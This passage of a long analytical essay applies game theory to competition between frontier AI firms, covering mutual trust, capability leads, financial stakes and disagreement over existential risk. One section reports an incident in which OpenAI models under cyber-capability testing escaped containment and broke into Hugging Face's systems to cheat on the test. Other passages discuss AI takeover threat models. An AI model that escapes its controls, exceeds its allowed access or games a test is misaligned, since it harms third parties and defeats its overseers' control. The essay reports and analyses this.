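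OpenAI's victories show how hard it is for these two companies to build trust. A researcher who changes jobs is one of the few people who can tell a firm how carefully its rival works, but a firm that expects to be sued has good reason not to ask new hires about their former employer. Neither ruling was about safety, so the victories do not show that OpenAI is trustworthy on it.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, which suggests that the two firms could keep a commercial dispute separate from their work on safety.

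### Working together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, whereas its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well.

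Each company had allowed a direct competitor to look for faults in its models and publish them, which a firm with much to hide would probably refuse. But customers were already using all of these models, and the tests could not reveal how much checking either company did before release or what it was building next. A single exercise is also weak evidence of whether a company would allow testing when it had just found a serious problem. Regular tests on dates fixed in advance would be better evidence, because a company could not withdraw unnoticed at a bad moment.

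Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

The Forum's six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other companies. Membership earned some points for information sharing, but each item was worth only about three percentage points, so this explains little of the gap. Members are also large companies with more staff to write and publish documents, and the Forum may have attracted firms that were already more forthcoming.

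Membership also doesn't show how much the firms tell one another. Wang and colleagues credited nine of the 16 companies with sharing information with other companies, and seven with belonging to a body that shares information about risks. They could not measure what any company passed on. A firm gives up little by warning others about a new way to trick chatbots, and the warning helps everyone. Admitting that an unreleased model has behaved dangerously is much harder, because it also reveals how far along that model is.

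### What rivals cannot see

Public promises and tests of released models don't show what a developer is using internally. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how such hidden progress can undermine restraint, and they cite METR's work on the gap between internal and released models.

Even the developer may not know exactly how capable its model is. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on a threshold of this kind. If it struggles to tell whether its own model has crossed one, it will rarely have strong evidence about a competitor's.

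Some outsiders can see more than a firm's rivals can. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only ones of the 16 companies that had signed agreements letting the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of models they use only internally. Competitors may not learn much from either arrangement, because a government tester may keep its findings confidential and a company can describe a good procedure without following it.

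Anthropic has gone further in its written commitments. If it has a model that could automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public risk report, it must show a nearly complete version to at least one independent reviewer. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish any disagreement, as long as it leaves out trade secrets. A competitor could learn from the review whether the safety case was sound without learning how to build the model.

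But Anthropic itself judges whether a model is capable enough to require the review. It also plans to have an outside party check about once a year whether it has followed its policy, but the check will cover procedures, not results. Chemical companies hired auditors to do much the same under Responsible Care, with no measurable effect on their emissions. Embedded evaluators, which the leading firms discussed later in 2026, would narrow the gap more because they could watch the work as it happened instead of relying on a finished report.

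### Which firms have the better grounds for trust

Among AI firms, OpenAI and Anthropic have the best evidence about whether they can trust each other. They have tested each other's models, given the government access to their own and published more about their safety work than most firms. Their bad relations matter less than they seem to, since a firm can dislike a competitor and still predict its behaviour. But the evidence is only partly reassuring, because both have weakened their safety frameworks and now make some of their restraint depend on what rivals do.

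Google is in less conflict with either company, and its latest revision strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. It has also been a member of the Forum from the start. But there is less evidence of how it behaves when a rival examines its models, so trust in Google has to depend more on what it publishes. Meta and Microsoft are even harder to judge because they compete less at the frontier and so have faced less pressure to break their promises.

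Pairs of firms that include xAI have the least reason for trust. xAI did not sign the White House commitments, it has revised its framework four times without explaining the changes, and its dispute with OpenAI has twice gone to court. Distrust of xAI could also affect how the other firms deal with one another. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only when all the competitors at or near the relevant level are careful. If xAI reached that level and Anthropic doubted its safeguards, Anthropic would no longer be bound to match Google and OpenAI, however careful they were.

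## What the firms stand to gain and lose now

A firm that distrusts its rivals may still show restraint if it would lose little by doing so. Model scores, financial filings and the aftermath of one serious incident give a rough idea of how much a firm stood to lose through restraint in 2026.

### Exposure: how far a careful firm would fall behind

Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 tests into one score for each model. It found that the best score rose by 14 points per year after September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into a gap in months. The table uses each developer's best model up to mid-June 2026.

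| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 161.0 | Less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April) | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max (May) | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.7 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta (April) | 148.9 | 11 |

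The margins of error are wide, and even Google's overlaps with OpenAI's. Google also trails partly because it had released nothing stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro by June. That model was less than a point behind the leaders when it came out.

The leading AI model changes often. Seventeen models held first place between February 2024 and June 2026, typically for about seven weeks. The lead has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. A firm that delays a model by a month may lose first place, but firms have usually had another chance to take it within months.

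Customers seem slow to leave. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40 percent more than a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left. But spending on AI was growing so fast that customers could have spent more with Anthropic while moving some work to its rivals. Switching may also be getting easier. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google also sell their own models.

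A delay might seem especially expensive for a firm with large bills for computing power. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. Together, these commitments average about $2.3 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, or about $3.7 billion a month (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

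However, Anthropic owes this money whether it uses the computers to train a new model or to test an old one. The bills lower R, T, S and P equally, so they do not change the trust threshold. They would matter if a delay left Anthropic unable to pay, but a delay of a few months seems unlikely to do that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion, before it sold shares worth roughly $105 billion.

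Some funding depends on speed. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A delay that reduced Anthropic's sales could therefore also reduce its funding.

A planned share sale can also put pressure on a firm. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that analysts think the first AI company to list could gain a decisive advantage, because investors might not want two huge offerings at once. That fear looks exaggerated, since Anthropic raised $79 billion in November even though SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June.

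Anthropic had also delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. It disclosed the delay in its prospectus, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. The delay might have lowered the price of its shares, but they still sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78.

A firm therefore seems to risk little by delaying for weeks. Delaying for a year would be much riskier, because the firm could miss several generations of models. It also might not hold out that long, since people who held back in the race experiment seemed to become more willing to race as they fell behind.

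### Advantage: what being first has been worth

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days from March 2023, more than three times as long as any model since. Yet Anthropic now sells more to businesses, and investors value it more highly. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), while Anthropic's November share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly.

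OpenAI still leads among consumers four years after it launched ChatGPT. Being first seems to have helped a company most when it let the company reach a mass audience before rivals had anything similar.

A firm that skips a month of testing today is unlikely to win a prize like that, though it might get a few extra weeks at the top of the rankings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top models had become so close that competition was shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness. Careful testing could help a firm compete on reliability.

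### Whether AI research by AI could make small leads grow

Firms would gain more from racing if the one with the best model could use it to build an even better one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

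Up to June, Epoch's index showed no such acceleration, as the best score was rising at a steady rate. But Globaia's later figure for the best score is 174, almost 13 points above June's. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 11 months, but it took less than six. Epoch sometimes revises old scores, but usually only slightly, so revisions probably don't explain the jump.

Faster progress can widen a lead in points without lengthening it in time. Suppose two firms follow the same path, one two months behind the other. If both advance by 14 points a year, the leader stays about 2 points ahead. If their speed doubles every six months, the leader is about 9 points ahead after a year, but the follower is still two months behind.

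The lead can grow in months only if the leader has something the follower lacks, such as more computing power or a better research model that it keeps to itself. The frequent changes of leader are evidence that no firm's lead had grown this way by mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about the future, because AI was doing less of the research then than it may do later. If each month brings more progress than the last, even a constant lag in months means a widening gap in capability, and a firm gives up more each time it pauses for a month.

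### Shared upside: whether firms own part of one another's success

Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6 percent. At the listing price, Google's shares were worth about $147 billion and Amazon's about $161 billion. Both companies make models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, so each gains something when Anthropic does well.

Such a stake could lower the trust threshold. In the trust-threshold example, the starting payoffs were R = 10, T = 8, S = 0 and P = 5. If Google received its own payoff plus 13.4 percent of Anthropic's, R would rise to 11.3, S to 1.1 and P to 5.7, while T would stay at 8 because Anthropic would get nothing. The threshold would fall from 0.71 to 0.58.

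Google's stake in Anthropic would be too small in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 12. Google would need more than 20 percent to get a higher payoff from mutual restraint than from racing while Anthropic held back. Amazon could reach 23.6 percent by converting all of its loans to Anthropic into shares, but it is a weaker competitor in frontier AI.

Google's stake gives Anthropic no new reason to hold back, because Anthropic does not share in Google's profits. Google also rents computers to Anthropic and takes a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud, so it profits from Anthropic's growth even if that growth comes from racing.

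Google cannot make Anthropic slow down, because its Anthropic shares carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of the board.

Other links between the firms are weaker. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). That stake is less than 1 percent of the company, and Nvidia could lose chip sales if every developer slowed down. Microsoft, long a major investor in OpenAI, bought a smaller stake in Anthropic.

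Anthropic also pays SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The payments give SpaceX a reason to want Anthropic to stay in business. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could also take computing power away from Anthropic, its rival.

If Google takes customers from Anthropic, a fund that owns shares in both gains on one holding and loses on the other, but it would lose on both if a disaster hurt the whole industry. Investors with shares in several AI companies might therefore favour common safety standards, but they have little power over a company whose founders control most of the votes.

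Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed another way to share gains in 2020. Under their windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any profits that reach a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. A company gives up little by promising early, when no company knows whether it will ever earn that much. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits exceeded $1 trillion. That is over 20 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its 2026 rate.

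A windfall clause would send the money to the public, so it would not give firms a share in a rival's success. It could still reduce the pressure to race by making the largest prize smaller. Paying part of the prize to rivals, as in Tan's model, would do more, because it would also reduce the loss from coming second.

### Shared downside: who paid for the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face can help show whether one firm's failure hurts its rivals. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when some of the models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems, mainly to cheat by finding answers to the test.

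Chris Painter, president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Among AI developers, OpenAI bore most of the visible losses. It paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned run of that kind of training on hold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but does not describe any effect on its customers' data or its products.

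Senators from both parties sent questions to OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). California and a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, each sued OpenAI. The campaign group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, but did not seek damages.

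OpenAI's rivals faced some new risks. The lawsuit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund names five companies. At the Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that developers in general should pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged lawmakers to consider making developers liable even without proof of fault when agents injure people or damage vital infrastructure. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, partly because of the incident. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and noted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

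Investors still bought Anthropic's shares four months after the incident. Oreskovic described the AI boom as going through an uncertain period, but linked this to changes in Nvidia's leadership and opposition to data centres. Interest in AI exclusions, which free an insurer from paying for certain losses, was already growing before OpenAI admitted its part in the incident. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) ran alongside an article about that interest from the day before the admission. The incident may have added to that interest, but it did not clearly raise the whole industry's insurance costs.

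The shared downside for AI firms was therefore small, especially compared with what nuclear operators faced after Three Mile Island. Amodei called the economic damage from this AI disaster minimal. A larger one might have a stronger effect.

A loss that falls only on the careless firm can encourage more restraint than one that every firm shares. If each firm that races loses 2 from the same starting payoffs, T falls to 6 and P to 3, and the trust threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.43. The public backlash in the earlier example lowered it only to 0.56, because a careful firm also lost when its rival was careless. OpenAI's losses should make other firms more careful if they believe the same could happen to them.

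### Developers outside an agreement

An agreement among a few leading firms would leave other developers free to catch up. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Stanford HAI considers the gap almost closed.

Open-weight models are particularly difficult because anyone can download them and their developers cannot take them back. According to Epoch AI, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, which at the usual rate of progress would equal about seven months rather than four, so the lags in the table of developers may be too high.

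Suppose the firms in an agreement take two years to make progress that would otherwise take one. An outsider that starts seven months behind and keeps its old speed reaches the same level after 19 months, five months before they do. If it starts four months behind, it reaches that level eight months before they do. Outsiders that learn from the leaders' models and research might slow down too, which would make the agreement last longer.

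This problem matters much more for a long slowdown than for a short delay for testing. If the leaders all wait an extra month, they keep most of their lead over the outsiders and have time to fix faults in the most capable models. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities its agents showed in the attack. Better safety at the leading firms would not stop others from using those models carelessly or maliciously.

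Safety limits can also send customers elsewhere. Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to deal with the attack because of restrictions on frontier models. Defending against a hack is an unusual task, but the case illustrates how all the members of an agreement on stricter limits could lose some business at once.

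American law could bind smaller American developers such as xAI and Meta, but it has much less power over Chinese ones. At the Senate hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. But China could restrict dangerous agents for its own reasons, as Gallego suggested, and still let its companies build more capable models as fast as they can.

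| Condition | Evidence from 2026 | Does it favour restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in June, and leads typically lasted seven weeks | Yes for a delay of weeks, probably not for a year |
| Low advantage | Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses, but ChatGPT kept its lead among consumers | Mostly, unless AI research by AI makes leads grow |
| Shared upside | Google and Amazon own 28 percent of Anthropic between them, without votes | Slightly, and mainly for the firms that own the shares |
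| Shared downside | OpenAI bore most of the cost of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's share sale still went well | Weakly, though OpenAI's own losses may deter carelessness |
| Few capable outsiders | Chinese models averaged seven months behind, and open-weight models four | No for a long slowdown, but a short delay is still possible |

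## Disagreement about how dangerous AI is

In Conitzer's example of self-improving AI, two firms with identical businesses could be in different games because they disagree about the danger. Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, even among the people who build it.

### How beliefs change the game

Suppose two firms each get a payoff of 10 if both show restraint. If there were no danger, each would get 12 if both raced, and if only one raced, it would get 16 and the other 4. But whenever either firm races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A firm that puts this chance at 30 percent therefore multiplies the payoffs of 12, 16 and 4 by 0.7.

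| Believed chance of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.2 | 10 | 11.4 | 3.8 | Deadlock | None |
| 30% | 11.2 | 10 | 8.4 | 2.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 | Assurance game | 0.67 |

If a firm puts the risk from racing at 16.7 percent, its expected payoff from mutual racing falls from 12 to 10, which equals its payoff from mutual restraint. Above that level of risk, the firm prefers mutual restraint. At 37.5 percent, its expected payoff from racing against a restrained rival falls from 16 to 10, and racing is no longer the better response to restraint.

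Suppose one firm puts the chance that racing ends in disaster at 5 percent and the other puts it at 50 percent. The first firm will race whatever the second does. The second firm knows this, and because it expects 6 from racing and only 2 from restraining alone, it races too. The first firm is content with this outcome, which it values at 11.4. The second thinks each firm would have been better off by 4 if both had restrained. Building trust would not help, because the second firm is right to expect the first to race.

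The worried firm might be able to pay the optimistic firm to agree to mutual restraint. By their own estimates, the optimistic firm would lose 1.4 from the agreement and the worried firm would gain 4, so a payment of 2 would leave each expecting to be better off. The optimistic firm could still gain 3.2 by forgoing the payment and racing alone, so the deal would need a penalty as well. Competitors who paid each other to slow down would also risk an antitrust case.

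The percentages in the table are the extra danger from racing, which public estimates of AI risk rarely isolate. If a chief executive expects a 20 percent chance of disaster however fast the firms go, every payoff shrinks by a fifth and the game is still a deadlock. So someone can sincerely believe that AI has a one in five chance of ruining the world and still see no point in slowing down.

### What the leaders have said

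Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave one of the few risk estimates that depend on how fast AI is built. In November 2026 he told an audience that building it as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" (Wilkins 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*). He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would leave people unable to live normally because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Two months earlier he had spoken only of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

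In early September 2026, Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). In an essay on pacing dated 12 September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Musk posted "Dario is right" in response, and repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk to mankind than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

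Scribner also gives percentages for two of the three, about 20% for Musk and 10% to 25% for Amodei. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quoted Amodei's range in November 2025, as his estimate of the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", so it predates both the Hugging Face attack and the faster progress he described in September.

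Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that slower development would be better. Both doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In 2023, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

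Senior staff have been blunter. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also estimated at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

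Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, disagrees with all of them. In Scribner's account, he calls any estimate a wild guess and considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is nearly the reverse of Musk's view. One argument on his side is that a system would need to plan over long periods, hide what it was doing and resist being shut down to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time could not cause such a loss of control.

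Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to the percentages because they aren't based on data and make a hunch sound like a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who gives 10 to 20 percent, concedes that such numbers are a "gut feeling". The estimates also change as people repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's figure as covering the next decade, then a few lines later restates it as the chance of destruction by 2030.

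The objection is fair, but it is no more a reason to accept a low estimate than a high one. A firm that refuses to guess still has to decide how fast to develop AI, and if it ignores the danger when deciding, it is acting as if the chance of harm were zero.

### What surveys of researchers found

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered one version of a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event. The table adds a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk.

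| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 (before 2100) | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | About 50% | 50.5% |

The respondents in the second and third rows had chosen to attend events about the danger of AI, so the differences mostly reflect who was surveyed. AI also advanced a great deal between the first survey and the others.

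A median doesn't show how far people disagree. Five people who all answered 5 percent would have a median of 5, but so would five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 25 and 50 percent. The second group would also have a mean of 16.2, so both its median and its mean would match the researchers'. If those answers were estimates of the danger from racing, three people in that group would be in a deadlock, one in a prisoner's dilemma and one in an assurance game.

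The actual spread of estimates was also wide. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48 percent gave extremely bad ones at least a 5 percent chance. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 percent.

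Researchers sound much calmer when nobody mentions extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 of them. Of these, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent saw about as many of each and 9 percent saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not a main concern in the answers, as RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains. The team had wanted to know whether the public debate reflected researchers' opinions, since "a few powerful voices" dominate it, in the words of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

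Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey for how it framed its questions. A direct question does make people put a number on something they may never have considered, but an open question records only what comes to mind first. A researcher can worry most about false information or lost jobs and still give extinction a 5 percent chance, so the two surveys are less contradictory than they look. The London survey also came before the models that reason at length and the Hugging Face attack.

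Estimates also depend on how the outcome is defined. The question in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concerns a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Someone who fears permanent loss of control without mass death could give a low number for that question and a high one for the 2023 question. Scribner reproduces the results of an MIT and University of Queensland survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 percent for false information. "Catastrophic" in that survey clearly covers much more than extinction.

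More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be more useful to firms than another percentage estimate of the risk, because it concerns what researchers want done. It does not show how large a risk they see, since someone might want a slowdown to protect jobs.

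A good record of forecasting AI capabilities does not settle how dangerous AI is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of one group of forecasters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. That is some reason to listen to them about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting what a powerful system will do.

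### When the most optimistic firm decides

Disagreement about risk is dangerous when any one firm can act alone, because the firm that most underestimates the danger can decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five well-meaning firms consider a project that would do more harm than good. Each studies it separately and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

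Their remedy is for each actor to give weight to the others' conclusions. If the five firms went ahead only when a majority thought the project safe, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall to about 1 percent. Giving every firm a veto would stop bad projects even more reliably, but it would also block a good one 41 percent of the time if each firm had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. Voting helps only because the firms' mistakes are independent, so it would not help if all five relied on the same faulty test.

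Competition makes the curse worse because the worried firm in the first table both suffers from the optimist's choice and races itself.

Still, the curse explains only part of what the leading firms do. If it explained everything, the most optimistic people would be building AI fastest. But Musk and Amodei have given much higher estimates of the risk than the median researcher did in 2023, so something else must be leading worried people to keep building it.

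### The Saviour's Trap

Tan suggests that each of them may think the world is safer if their own company wins, and calls this the Saviour's Trap. In the earlier example from Tan's model, with a deployment cost of 10 and a 20 percent risk of a disaster in which each player would lose 200, going first was better only if AGI was worth more than 12.5.

Suppose that a firm still puts its own risk at 20 percent but thinks its rival's is 25. It believes that going first lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × 200 = 10. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It exactly covers the cost of deployment, so the firm would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. If a disaster cost 400, the premium would double to 20, so such a firm has more reason to hurry the more it fears a disaster.

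Both firms can reason this way, although they cannot both be the safer one. Tan finds the same logic in the leaders' explanations. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Musk has also indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him, which is a reason to join even for someone who does not believe xAI is safer.

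The trap works differently from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan describes it as a form of the curse. Under the curse, the firm that acts is the one that sees the least danger, but in the trap it may be the one that sees the most.

Again, the most worried firms race hardest only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might wait, the 5-point difference raises the trust threshold from 60 to 67 percent. A disaster that cost 400 would then lower it to 33 percent. A firm that thinks it is the safest therefore needs more trust than one that does not, but a greater fear of disaster still makes it more willing to wait.

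### Whether the leaders mean what they say

Critics suspect that warnings about AI serve the people who give them. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, describes Amodei's January 2026 essay as partly a marketing message. Anthropic is known for safety, and many of its precautions also make its models more reliable for business customers. Kahn does not think Amodei was insincere.

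Rivals also have reason to discount such statements because each firm in the first table gains if the other slows down, whatever its own view of the danger. A firm that privately thought the chance was 5 percent could benefit from talking as if it were 50 percent.

Some evidence suggests that AI executives' stated fears are sincere. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". According to Coxon's posts, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), many executives tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. Coxon also accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, so he was probably not trying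 to promote their products. However, his posts are one person's account of private conversations.

The companies' conduct is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement condemning Anthropic for what it called a reckless race to recursive self-improvement (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*). Wilkins asks why Christiano sits on OpenAI's board if he believes what he says. But racing alone does not show that a firm is lying about how dangerous it thinks AI is, because a firm that sees a 50 percent danger and one that sees a 5 percent danger will both race against a rival that races.

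A firm's behavior is better evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is when it would lose little by holding back. Gibson reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. The delay is consistent with real concern, but OpenAI had just caused a serious incident and also had its reputation to protect. According to Kahn, Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge makes it less likely that they are motivated by money, but it is not evidence either way about whether their fears are justified.

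People can also hold a belief sincerely because it suits them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may know more, because they use models that outsiders have not seen. They may also like to think their work is very important, and people who expected little from AI would have been less likely to join. Interviews with 25 people cannot separate these explanations. Sceptics can have an interest in their view too, since LeCun also runs a company.

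### Whether incidents and tests have narrowed the gap

The leaders have moved closer together on how fast AI development should go. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, Musk agreed with him, and Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering it. There is less evidence that they have moved closer on how great the danger is. Musk's estimate of 20 percent was already within Amodei's range, and LeCun's view is still far outside it.

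An incident can widen firms' disagreement about how dangerous AI is, even if all of them learn from it. Suppose an event like the Hugging Face attack is twice as likely if racing would end in disaster as if racing would be harmless. The table shows how three firms should revise their estimates of the probability of disaster.

| Before the incident | After | Game before | Game after |
|---|---|---|---|
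| 5% | 9.5% | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 30% | 46% | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| 50% | 67% | Assurance game, threshold 0.67 | Assurance game, threshold 0.36 |

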